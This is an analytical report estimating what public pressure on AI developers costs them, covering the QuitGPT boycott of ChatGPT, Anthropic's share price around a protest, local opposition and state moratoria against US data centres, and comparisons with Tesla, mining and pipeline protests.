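QuitGPT asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions and delete the app. Its early complaints were mostly about politics. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to the pro-Trump fund MAGA Inc. and another $25 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns against AI regulation. Resist and Unsubscribe, a wider boycott of technology companies that began in February 2026, recommended QuitGPT to anyone who wanted to take only one action. It also accused ChatGPT of helping ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

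The boycott drew far more attention when OpenAI agreed on 27 February to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, after Anthropic had refused to grant similar access. By 1 March the campaign had mobilised more than 1.5 million people, according to the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

OpenAI made a partial concession within days. Sam Altman wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He promised to amend the contract so that the government would not use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens, but he kept the contract.

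Even cancelling it might not have been very expensive. In 2025 the Pentagon had awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. If the 2026 deal was about the same size, the loss of 830,000 subscribers for a year would have cost OpenAI as much as walking away. QuitGPT was therefore pressing a demand with a low concession cost, as Google's staff did over Project Maven, and the amendment that Altman offered cost less still. (He was also facing criticism from the press and from people inside the industry, so the boycott can't take all the credit.)

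### How many people left

QuitGPT's largest claim was more than 2.5 million supporters, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. That total included people who had cancelled, but also people who had only promised to give up ChatGPT or posted about the boycott online, so it could include people who had never paid OpenAI. In June, Everything-PR reported a claim of 700,000 pledges to cancel. The lower figure probably reflects a narrower count, not a loss of supporters.

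Sensor Tower, a company that estimates mobile app use, provides better evidence. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports its finding that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. Downloads fell 13% that day and another 5% on Sunday. One-star reviews in Apple's app store rose 775% on Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Without a starting number, these percentages do not show how many people left. A 295% rise in US deletions of ChatGPT would mean about 150,000 extra deletions in a day if the normal daily figure is 50,000, but about 30,000 if it is 10,000.

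Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and only about one in 18 ChatGPT users had one in early 2026. OpenAI then had around 50 million paying subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users. When a free user leaves, OpenAI no longer pays to answer their questions, but it loses the chance to show them adverts or sell them a subscription later.

The table gives the cost of cancellations under different readings of QuitGPT's claims. The last column uses OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, multiplied by four.

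| Reading | Subscriptions cancelled | Cost over a year | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million supporters, of whom one in 18 paid | 139,000 | $33m | 0.1% |
| All 700,000 people who pledged | 700,000 | $168m | 0.4% |
| A round million | 1,000,000 | $240m | 0.6% |
| All 2.5 million supporters | 2,500,000 | $600m | 1.5% |

The figure in the first row is probably too low, because people who join a boycott of ChatGPT are more likely than most users to have been paying for it. The figure in the last row is certainly too high if any of the participants only shared a post.

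### How long a cancellation lasts

Every row assumes that the subscriber would otherwise have paid for the whole year, but many would not have. Researchers led by Mark Egan of Harvard Business School studied card payments by 174 million US consumers and found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each keep between 20% and 45% of their subscribers for a year, according to *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026).

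If subscribers leave at a steady rate and a share *r* of them remain after a year, the average subscriber pays for this fraction of the year:

**(1 − r) ÷ (−ln r)**

The fraction is 0.69 with 45% remaining and 0.50 with 20% remaining. A million cancellations would therefore cost only about $120 million to $165 million, because many of those customers would have left later anyway. The correction is smaller if boycotters would otherwise have been unusually loyal, and larger if they resubscribe after a few months.

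There is little direct evidence of how long QuitGPT's effect lasted. The Sensor Tower figures cover a single weekend. *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* (ContentGrip) reported that ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users soon afterwards. The campaign continued, and in June *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as gaining attention while OpenAI considered a public listing. But OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half between the second and third quarters, so any lasting damage was small compared with the company's growth.

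It is also unclear how many of the weekend's departures QuitGPT caused. The campaign had run for weeks before 28 February without a comparable spike, and the spike came the day after the Pentagon deal. Many people may have deleted the app because of the news without ever hearing of QuitGPT. A campaign can still add to a company's losses at such a moment by telling angry customers exactly what to do and by keeping a list of them for next time.

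### Switching to another developer

Many of those who left ChatGPT apparently went to Claude. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on 27 February and 51% on 28 February, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Tech Newsday. If each rise was measured against the day before, downloads doubled in two days. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the US that Saturday and the most popular across all phones by Monday. Claude had already been growing quickly, so not every new user had left ChatGPT.

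A subscriber who switches from a $20-a-month ChatGPT plan to a $20-a-month Claude plan moves $240 a year from OpenAI to Anthropic, and the industry's revenue does not change. For people worried about catastrophe, this kind of boycott only shifts money between competitors, because Anthropic is also training more capable models. PauseAI wants both companies to stop.

The Harvard research suggests that this is what usually happens. Lisa reports that consumers see ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as close substitutes and are much less loyal to any one of them than to AI itself. A boycott of one company is therefore easy to join, since supporters give up very little, but most of them will keep paying for AI. The exceptions are people who already subscribe to two services and drop one. The researchers found that paying for more than one service has become less common as the leading models have improved.

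A boycott of every developer would avoid the problem, but it would be much harder for supporters. People boycotting only OpenAI can switch to Claude, while people boycotting the whole industry would have to work without AI or run an older model on their own computers. QuitGPT's organisers, as quoted by Resist and Unsubscribe, think the most effective boycotts were "narrow and easy", which a boycott of all frontier AI would not be.

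Switching can still help campaigners whose demand a single company could meet. If customers reliably moved to the first developer to admit outside evaluators, for example, each company would have a reason to be first. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms won it customers in a similar way. Rewarding a company for pausing alone would be harder, because its models would fall behind. In the Harvard data, switching peaks around major model releases, so customers who joined in protest might leave when a rival released a better model.

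A campaign aimed at the general public also reaches few people who have anything to cancel. Only about 2.9% of US consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026. To find a million subscribers among randomly chosen Americans, QuitGPT would have to reach about 34 million people. (Card records may miss people who pay through an app store, which would make the search somewhat easier.)

### Business customers

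A consumer boycott can directly affect only the revenue a developer gets from consumers. That share is small at Anthropic, where business customers bring in about 80% of revenue. OpenAI is more exposed. Early in 2026, it said businesses brought in roughly 40% of its revenue, and it expected that share to reach about half by the end of the year.

At third-quarter revenue, that leaves about $3.4 billion a quarter from other customers at Anthropic and $5 billion to $6 billion at OpenAI. A consumer boycott that removed a tenth of this would cost Anthropic $0.34 billion a quarter, or 2% of its total revenue, and OpenAI $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion, or 5% to 6%. OpenAI would therefore lose about two and a half to three times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic, so ChatGPT was a sensible target for QuitGPT, whatever the campaign's reasons for choosing it.

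Businesses are less likely than individual customers to join a boycott. A bank that has built Claude into its software would have to test a replacement and rewrite parts of its systems, and the person who decides will probably be judged on cost and reliability. Businesses do change suppliers for those reasons, so protest might tip a decision that was already close. It would probably work best when it comes from a customer's own staff, or when the customer is a university or charity with a reputation to protect.

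Governments are also customers, and they can leave for different reasons than consumers do. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's work because it kept its usage limits, though it also gained many individual users. A developer that gives in to consumers may have to disappoint a customer that spends far more.

### What an abnormal return is

Protest can also change how investors value a company. A fall in its share price on the day of a protest means little by itself, since the whole market might have fallen. Researchers therefore calculate an abnormal return, which is the difference between the share's actual return and the return they would have expected from the market's movement:

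**abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)**

Here *R* is the share's return that day and *M* is the market's. The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from an earlier period, often several months of daily prices. The number *b* measures how strongly the share usually follows the market.

Suppose a company's shares usually move one and a half times as much as the market, and *a* is zero. On the day of a protest, the market falls 2% and the shares fall 3.5%. The expected return was −3%, so the market accounts for most of the fall, and the abnormal return is −0.5%. Other news that day might have caused the abnormal return, so researchers average over many protests.

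### What the studies found

Brayden King and Sarah Soule's *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007) is the standard study of investor reactions to protest. It measured abnormal stock returns around protests against US companies between 1962 and 1990 that the New York Times had reported. It is usually cited for falls of roughly 0.4% to 1%. The falls were larger when protests concerned workers or consumers, and when they received more coverage. They were smaller when the press had already written a lot about the company, probably because investors then had other information to weigh against the protesters' message.

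Two of those findings suggest that AI safety protests would have a small effect. They are mainly about catastrophe rather than labour or consumer complaints, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that get the most media coverage in the world. The sample also leaves out protests that the New York Times did not cover, which presumably moved share prices less.

King's later work on boycotts between 1990 and 2005, published in 2008, also found that media attention mattered, with companies more likely to concede to boycotts that attracted a lot of it. This fits QuitGPT, where a weekend of bad headlines led Altman to make a promise before anyone could have known how much revenue was at stake.

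In *Movements, Markets and Fields* (2011), Tim Bartley and Curtis Child found that campaigns against sweatshops affected share prices and also reduced sales at some kinds of company. In contrast, Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan (1999) found that the campaign for investors to sell their shares in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa had little visible effect on those companies' share prices. When some investors sell on principle, others can buy the shares slightly more cheaply, and the price soon recovers. The South Africa campaign was much larger than anything AI safety groups have organised.

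### A loss on paper

A fall of 0.4% to 1% is $4 billion to $10 billion for a company worth $1 trillion, and $7 billion to $17.5 billion for Anthropic, at $1.75 trillion. A lower share price makes shareholders poorer but leaves the company's cash, customers and bills unchanged, so the fall is not directly comparable to the cost of a three-month pause, even though it is as large as some estimates of that cost. The price may also recover within days, while sales lost during a pause may never be recovered.

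A lower share price costs the company money when it sells new shares. If Anthropic wanted to raise $10 billion after a 1% fall, it would have to issue about 1% more shares, and its existing owners would give up roughly $100 million of value. A lower price can also make share awards less attractive to staff, and it reduces what executives receive when they sell. CP24's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth more than $280 million just after the listing, so a 1% lower price would have cost each of them about $2.8 million.

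Protesters who want to put pressure on investors would do better to act before a share sale. Buyers in Anthropic's listing paid $83 a share, a price set before trading began on 19 November. The crowd gathered outside the headquarters after the price was set, so it could not reduce what the sellers received per share. The sale eventually raised $93.5 billion, including extra shares for the banks that ran it, and a price 1% lower would have cut that by more than $900 million. According to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, so its investors will be most sensitive to bad news in the months before then.

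### Anthropic's shares after the protest

Anthropic's shares fell sharply on the day of the protest, but the blockade in San Francisco cannot explain most of the fall. Trading began just before 9 am San Francisco time. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the price rising above $111 and dropping well below $100 within minutes. Protesters did not block the doorway until about noon, an hour before the market closed, and the arrests came after the close.

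The shares then swung widely for two weeks:

| Date | Closing price | Change on the day | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | 17% above the offer price | US share indexes at seven-month lows |
| 24 November | $81.91 | About −6% | Technology selloff, share sales by executives |
| 27 November | About $91.90 | +11% | Nasdaq up 2.3% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +16% | Anthropic delays training its next model |
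| 3 December | $119.68 | — | Industry push for stronger encryption |

By 24 November, Anthropic's shares had fallen about 16% from their first-day close. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, reports that they touched $75.61 during that session. A Reuters report carried by CP24 links the decline to a broad selloff in technology shares, high valuations, rising interest rates, and competition from cheaper models that anyone can download. These factors leave little of the decline to be explained by a protest of about a hundred people.

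Nobody could calculate a proper abnormal return for 19 November anyway. The shares had never traded before, so there was no history from which to estimate *a* and *b*. And even with a history, swings this large would hide a typical protest effect. If a share's daily return has a standard deviation of σ, an average effect of size *e* stands out from chance, at roughly two standard errors, only after about

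**(2σ ÷ e)²**

separate protests. If Anthropic's shares keep moving with a standard deviation of 8% a day, it would take 256 protests to detect an average fall of 1%. For a steadier company with a standard deviation of 1.5%, nine would do.

The rise on 30 November came after Anthropic did a little of what protesters want by announcing that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. By the share-value method used earlier for longer pauses, a six-week delay in all future profits should reduce the company's value by about 1%. Instead, the shares opened about 7% higher (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.45%.

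Investors may have liked the delay. The Korean news report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) mentions the view that the delay increased trust in the company, but also cites bargain hunting after the previous week's fall. The shares had already risen 11% on the previous trading day, without any announcement of a delay (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). There was also news that Anthropic had found a weakness in a form of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Shares in security companies jumped, and investors may have bought Anthropic shares because the finding was evidence of how capable its models are.

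A single day's rise in the share price is poor evidence that slowing down is good for shareholders. It is somewhat better evidence that a short delay doesn't frighten them, since a strong fear of delay should have held the price back even on a day of good news. By 3 December the shares had closed higher still, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Managers now have a weaker excuse for refusing a six-week delay because of how the market might react, though investors could react very differently to a year-long pause with no agreed end.

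### The protests against Tesla

The closest large comparison is the 2025 campaign against the carmaker Tesla. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, was leading the Trump administration's effort to cut federal spending and staff. From February, protesters gathered outside Tesla showrooms and urged people to sell their Tesla cars and shares. On the biggest day, 29 March, organisers planned protests at all 277 Tesla showrooms and service centres in the US and at hundreds of sites abroad. Local crowds ranged from a handful of people to several hundred. If the US sites averaged 100 people, about 28,000 would have taken part, nearly a hundred times as many as marched against AI in London in February 2026.

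Tesla delivered about 337,000 cars in the first quarter of 2025, 50,000 (13%) fewer than a year earlier. At around $42,000 a car, that is $2.1 billion less revenue. Over the whole year, deliveries fell by about 9%.

The protests caused only part of this, and perhaps a small part. Tesla was changing its production lines for a new version of the Model Y, its best-selling car, and said it lost several weeks of output as a result. Chinese rivals were selling cheaper electric cars. The protests also began halfway through the quarter. If they accounted for a tenth of the drop, which is a guess, they cost Tesla about $210 million in sales, or 1% of its quarterly revenue.

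Dislike of Musk is even harder to separate from the protests, because it both reduced sales and motivated the protesters. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), Kenneth Gillingham and three colleagues at Yale estimated its effect by comparing monthly car registrations in US counties with different political leanings. They estimate that Tesla would have sold between 1 million and 1.26 million more cars in the US from October 2022 to April 2025 without Musk's political activities. Protesters were active for less than three months of that period, so most of the lost sales came before the campaign began.

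Comparing sales near showrooms with and without pickets may not isolate the effect of the protests, because protesters probably chose places where many people already disliked Musk. On 29 March they also tried to cover every showroom in the country, which left few for comparison. The effect of QuitGPT is similarly hard to isolate because anger about the Pentagon deal prompted both the boycott and many of the cancellations.

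The Yale study also found that Musk's politics increased sales of other companies' electric and hybrid cars by 17% to 22%. Most of the customers Tesla lost wanted a different electric car, just as many of the users who left ChatGPT wanted a different chatbot. Switching to competitors suited the Tesla protesters because they objected to Musk, but it would not suit a campaign against electric cars in general.

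Tesla protesters could also reach customers at the showrooms where they came to buy, an advantage that AI protesters lack. Even so, investors soon regained confidence. Tesla's shares lost more than half their value between December 2024 and March 2025, then reached a new high by December 2025. In November 2025, after months of weak sales, more than three-quarters of shareholder votes backed a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion. He had left his government role in May, which was roughly what the protesters wanted, but his appointment was limited to 130 days and was due to end then anyway.

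## Delays to data centres

Delaying one gigawatt of data centre capacity by a month probably costs the companies involved between $30 million and $1.2 billion. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Even the low figure is around eight times the highest estimate of what a half-day blockade of Anthropic's lobby would cost. In 2026, local campaigns stopped or delayed US projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the campaigners mostly worried about electricity bills, water and noise rather than catastrophe caused by AI.

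### Why building sites are exposed

The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Before a company can build one, a county or town usually has to approve the use of the land, a utility has to agree to supply power, and the site may need a lot of water for cooling. Residents can influence most of those decisions. Fifty people may have more influence at a county meeting, where enough of them may be regular voters to worry the officials, than outside Anthropic's office, where they cannot stop a training run.

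Community opposition stopped 16 US data centre projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to a count by Relae reported in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments stopped 11 of them, seven by formally refusing permission and four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

In July 2026, Quality Technology Services abandoned a 2,100-acre data centre project near a Civil War battlefield in Virginia after years of planning, according to S&P Global. Protests and lawsuits had delayed the project.

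A delay can also cost a company money even if it eventually builds the site. The company buys land, orders equipment and hires contractors long before the first customer pays, and its lenders charge interest throughout. The later the delay comes, the more the company has already spent without earning a return.

### How many projects

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts data centre projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* lists 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, for the first quarter. The total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, but TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) notes that these made up more than half of the large developments the group began tracking in those months.

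Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports results from Heatmap Pro, a data service that tracks energy and data centre projects. Heatmap Pro surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media, and counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition.

| Who counted | Period | What counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | — | $156bn |
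| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130bn |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68bn |
| Heatmap Pro | 2026 to early October | Cancelled | — | $260bn |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September 2026 | Cancelled | — | $130bn |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64bn |

The total for 2025 comes from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026).

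For the third quarter, Heatmap Pro's figure is twice Relae's. The projects Relae counts average $4 billion each, compared with $1.7 billion for those Data Center Watch counted in the first quarter, so Relae may be missing smaller ones. Heatmap Pro thinks its own total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose how much their developers plan to spend. The totals could also be too high, because some projects cancelled after opposition may have been cancelled for other reasons, such as the developer losing its customer or failing to get power. Heatmap Pro and Data Center Watch also sell their data, which gives them an incentive to report large totals.

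Many blocked or delayed projects may still go ahead. Data Center Watch's earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years and found $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the first quarter of 2026 had the same mix, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed $93 billion. Heatmap Pro's data look worse for developers, since about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled.

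Industrial Info Resources counts 2,441 US data centres due to start construction between 2026 and 2028, worth $2.48 trillion in total. Heatmap Pro's $260 billion of cancellations is about a tenth of that, though the two lists may not cover the same projects.

### The moratoria of 2026

New York became the first state to pause new large data centres on 14 July 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul's order covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. State officials are using the pause to study how data centres affect the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. It lasts up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Some lawmakers want the state to go further, and by early December a bill with stringent rules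 for data centres was on its way to Hochul's desk, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

Texas matters more to the industry, and its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said in November 2025 that he wanted it to be an "epicenter of AI development". He later reversed course, according to Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026). On 3 August 2026 he stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's main grid, and on 21 September, with his re-election vote approaching, he paused their environmental permits. Both pauses last until the state has audited the planned sites' use of power, water and tax breaks. About 300 large data centres could face delays, but the August order did not affect many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*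 (2026).

Other states have mostly held back. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. By July, lawmakers in 13 more states had considered bills to ban or delay construction, and six of those bills had failed. Towns and counties have been much more willing to act. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

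### A project's value and the cost of delaying it

A project's full value overstates the loss from delaying it. A family whose $500,000 house is finished a month late pays another month's rent, plus interest on whatever it has already borrowed. Cancellation also costs less than the headline figure, because a company that drops a $4 billion project at the planning stage keeps nearly all of the money and can spend it elsewhere.

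For a data centre, a rough monthly loss is

**S × (1 − e) × m + K × i ÷ 12**

where:

- *S* is the monthly sales that the capacity would have supported;
- *e* is the share of those sales that the AI developer can serve from other sites;
- *m* is the share of the lost sales that the developer would have kept after paying for the computing and other costs it now avoids;
- *K* is the money already spent on the site;
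- *i* is the yearly cost of that money.

The first part is the AI developer's lost profit, and the second is the financing cost, which the site's builder usually bears. Using all the lost sales instead of the share *m* would count some money twice, because the rent the AI developer pays for computing covers the builder's interest.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing in 2025 and an annual revenue run rate of more than $20 billion. This works out to a little over $10 billion a year per gigawatt. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including the chips. The other inputs are guesses.

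| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the project | Awaiting permits | Half built | Finished, awaiting power |
| Sales supported per month | $0.83bn | $1bn | $1.67bn |
| Share served from other sites | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Share of lost sales kept as profit | 15% | 40% | 50% |
| Money already spent | $1bn | $25bn | $50bn |
| Yearly cost of money | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Developer's lost profit | $25m | $200m | $750m |
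| Financing cost | $7m | $190m | $420m |
| **Loss per month** | **$32m** | **$390m** | **$1.2bn** |

The stage of the project matters most for the financing cost, which is about 60 times higher for a finished site than for one awaiting permits. Most local opposition comes early, so the low case is more typical.

If a data centre is delayed, the developer can probably serve only a small share of the affected demand from other sites at the moment. In the first half of 2026, only 1.4% of capacity in the main North American markets was vacant, and customers had leased 80.4% of what was under construction, according to figures from the property firm CBRE reported in Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. A developer could still make some capacity available by limiting free usage or steering customers to smaller models.

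Delays can also overlap. If a site is already waiting for a grid connection, a zoning dispute during the same months does not delay it further. Construction often runs late anyway. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 slipped. In such cases, part of the delay that trackers attribute to opposition may cost the company nothing.

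The $130 billion of projects in Data Center Watch's first-quarter count comes to 2.6 gigawatts at $50 billion a gigawatt. If opposition delayed all of them by six months, the loss would be $0.5 billion in the low case and $6 billion in the middle case, or between 0.4% and 5% of the $130 billion. But announced values may leave out the chips, and a gigawatt without chips might cost only $15 billion. In that case, both the capacity and the loss would be more than three times as large.

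State moratoria could cost more. When Hochul signed her order, projects that would together use more than 12 gigawatts were seeking grid connections in New York. If half of that capacity was for data centres that companies would have built, a year's delay would cost $2.3 billion even in the low case. However, many of the projects were probably speculative, and some of the rest could be built in other states.

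### Mines and a pipeline

Mining companies have dealt with local opposition for much longer than data centre developers. *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (Franks et al., 2014) measured what it costs them, using 50 cases of serious conflict between communities and mining or energy companies. The research also drew on 45 confidential interviews with industry experts, according to the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *A Launchpad for Deeper Analysis into the Business Case*. A mining project that costs $3 billion to $5 billion to build could expect each week of delay to cost about $20 million, mostly in lost sales.

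That is $87 million a month, or 1.7% to 2.9% of the project's cost. The middle estimate for a data centre is 0.8% and the high estimate is 2.3%, so the mining figure suggests the middle estimate may be too low for a site close to opening. Several interviewees gave the $20 million figure, and the researchers checked it against project accounts, but it applies to one size of mine and is not an average of all 50 cases.

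The same research found that delays cost far less early on. Interviewees put the loss at $10,000 a day during initial exploration and $50,000 a day during advanced exploration, compared with nearly $3 million a day for the large projects. Managers in charge of a site could also spend 30% to 50% of their working hours on conflict, whereas companies assumed 5%.

Long delays often end in cancellation, after which a monthly estimate is no longer useful. In a separate study of 29 land disputes in African farming, also summarised by the Columbia centre, six projects fell more than 1,000 days behind, and the companies cancelled or sold five of them.

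The Dakota Access oil pipeline shows that opposition can cost a company a lot of money even when the project goes ahead. The owners planned to spend $3.8 billion on a line from North Dakota to Illinois. In 2016 the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe and thousands of supporters camped near the route, and many later pressed banks to withdraw from the project. Carla Fredericks and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder estimated in *Social Cost and Material Loss* (2018) that the project cost its owners at least $7.5 billion. If opposition caused the whole overrun, it cost them at least $3.7 billion, about as much as the original budget. Big construction projects often exceed their budgets for other reasons, so opposition probably caused only part of the overrun.

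The same researchers added $4.4 billion for accounts that customers closed at the banks behind the project. This exaggerates the banks' loss. When a city withdraws $1 billion, its bank has $1 billion less to lend but also owes the city $1 billion less, so it loses only the profit it would have made on the deposit.

The Dakota Access pipeline has carried oil commercially since June 2017. When the protests were at their largest, the owners had already laid most of the pipe. Abandoning it would have meant writing off billions of dollars and losing years of income, which was more than the disruption cost them. Data centre opponents usually act earlier, when the company has spent little and can look for another site, so they tend to win when a delay costs the company least. A campaign that waited until a data centre was nearly finished could cost the company far more per month of delay, but it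 would probably lose.

### Is this AI safety protest?

Most opposition to data centres is not motivated by concern about AI safety. The earlier Data Center Watch report lists higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space as common complaints. Fortune (2026) quotes a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, who objected that developers do not pay for new infrastructure: "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." Abbott gave much the same reasons for the Texas pause.

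Local opposition to data centres is also far bigger than the AI safety movement. TechSpot reports 843 groups across every state except Hawaii, and one petition against a project in Tennessee gathered more than 500,000 signatures. A Gallup survey found that 70% of Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area. By comparison, London's largest AI safety march drew about 300 people.

Safety campaigners have joined the opposition to data centres, but mostly in minor roles. The clearest example is Irreplaceable, which complains about electricity bills. Local groups are also starting to receive outside money. The Climate Emergency Fund has put half its money towards them, according to BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*, though its name suggests that its main concern is the climate.

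The difference in motives matters because companies can satisfy residents without giving PauseAI the slowdown in AI it wants. They can pay for grid upgrades, install cooling systems that reuse water, or build further from houses. If such measures added 1% to the cost of a $50 billion site, they would cost $500 million, a little more than five or six weeks' delay in the middle case. A sensible company would pay and start building, and residents would get lower bills.

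Some residents will accept nothing except the company leaving, but even they may not care whether the data centre opens in the next county. Safety campaigners could still gain from the delay, since a shortage of computing power limits training whatever its cause. But the campaigners would be relying on a movement that has no reason to keep working with them once it gets what it wants.

### What Anthropic's investors asked

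Anthropic rents most of its computing, so its plans depend on whether other companies can build data centres. In August 2026, CNBC reported that people familiar with the matter expected Anthropic's share prospectus to name public backlash against AI as a key risk. According to 杨's Chinese summary of the report, *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*, investors at early meetings had repeatedly asked Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, about competition, cheaper open models and a possible slowdown in data centre construction.

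Anthropic's prospectus came out days before the midterm elections. Based on it, Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, considers the company "rightly worried about its regulatory future". Tiarsmith (2026), in *As Anthropic's IPO Looms, The Company Faces A Significant Risk*, reports an Oxford economist's view that the biggest threat to Anthropic's ambitions comes from county zoning boards and town halls across Ohio, Texas and Georgia.

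Companies use a prospectus to warn investors about almost everything. Anthropic's prospectus even warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The investors' questions are better evidence of concern about construction than a prospectus warning, because the investors were not required to ask them.

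Anthropic would bear only part of the loss from a delay. It has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, but a supplier whose site opens late may have to wait for payment. In the middle case, nearly half of the monthly loss is financing cost, which the builder would bear unless the contract passed it on.

### Moving sites and using less computing

Companies can respond to opposition by building somewhere else, and the industry is still growing fast. Construction in the main North American markets reached a record 7,481 megawatts in the first half of 2026, up about 25% on a year earlier. US data centre investment in the second quarter was $49.3 billion, up 22%, according to Industrial Info Resources. Opposition has not stopped this growth, but the figures do not show how much faster it would have been without opposition. Falling vacancy suggests that customers wanted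 more capacity than they got.

Moving is also getting harder. A company that leaves one county will probably find an opposition group in the next, and Data Center Watch now tracks similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. A new site requires new permits and another request for power, which perhaps delays the project by a year. At the low rate, a year's delay to one gigawatt costs about $380 million. This is less than 1% of the cost of building the site, so a company that can find another site will usually prefer moving to cancelling the project.

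Efficiency gains make up for a delayed data centre only if customers don't want the extra computing, and the shortage of vacant space suggests that they do. Suppose a developer has four gigawatts, is waiting for a fifth, and gets 10% more work out of each gigawatt every quarter. After three quarters, its four gigawatts do as much as 5.3 did at the start, which is enough to replace the missing gigawatt at its original efficiency. But the fifth gigawatt would have become more efficient too, giving the developer the equivalent of 6.7, so it is still 20% short.

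In a shortage, the developer can also choose what to cut. It could give free users slower service or lower limits and still train its next model on schedule. Its sales would suffer, but the work that worries safety campaigners would continue.

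## Pressure through governments, and the developers' 2026 calls to slow down

If AI safety campaigners could persuade a government to slow every developer at once, they would not need to cost any one developer billions of dollars. So far their efforts have produced little more than a letter, a debate and some proposed amendments in Britain. In 2026 the leading developers began calling for a slowdown themselves, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Accidents and the speed of AI progress explain those moves better than protest does, but protest may have made them a little easier.

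### Voters and customers

Opponents of data centres win mainly because county boards and governors can refuse permission. AI safety groups want national governments to use the same kind of power over the training of new models. A law would also bind a developer's rivals, which removes much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down alone. The developer would have to obey it even if protests had never cost the company money.

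A small group can threaten a legislator's seat more easily than a company's revenue. Suppose a member of Parliament won her seat by 2,000 votes. If 1,001 of her supporters switched to the runner-up, she would lose it. If the same 1,001 people instead cancelled $20-a-month ChatGPT subscriptions for a year, OpenAI would lose about $240,000, or a little over three minutes of revenue.

But few people base their vote on a single issue, and she is only one of 650 MPs. A government may also fear that slowing its own developers would let other countries get ahead, much as a company fears losing customers to a rival.

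### King's political mediation model

Brayden King's research on boycotts helps explain why companies sometimes give in to campaigns that cost them little. In social movement research, "political mediation" means that the same protest can succeed or fail depending on the political conditions around it. King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) applied this idea to companies.

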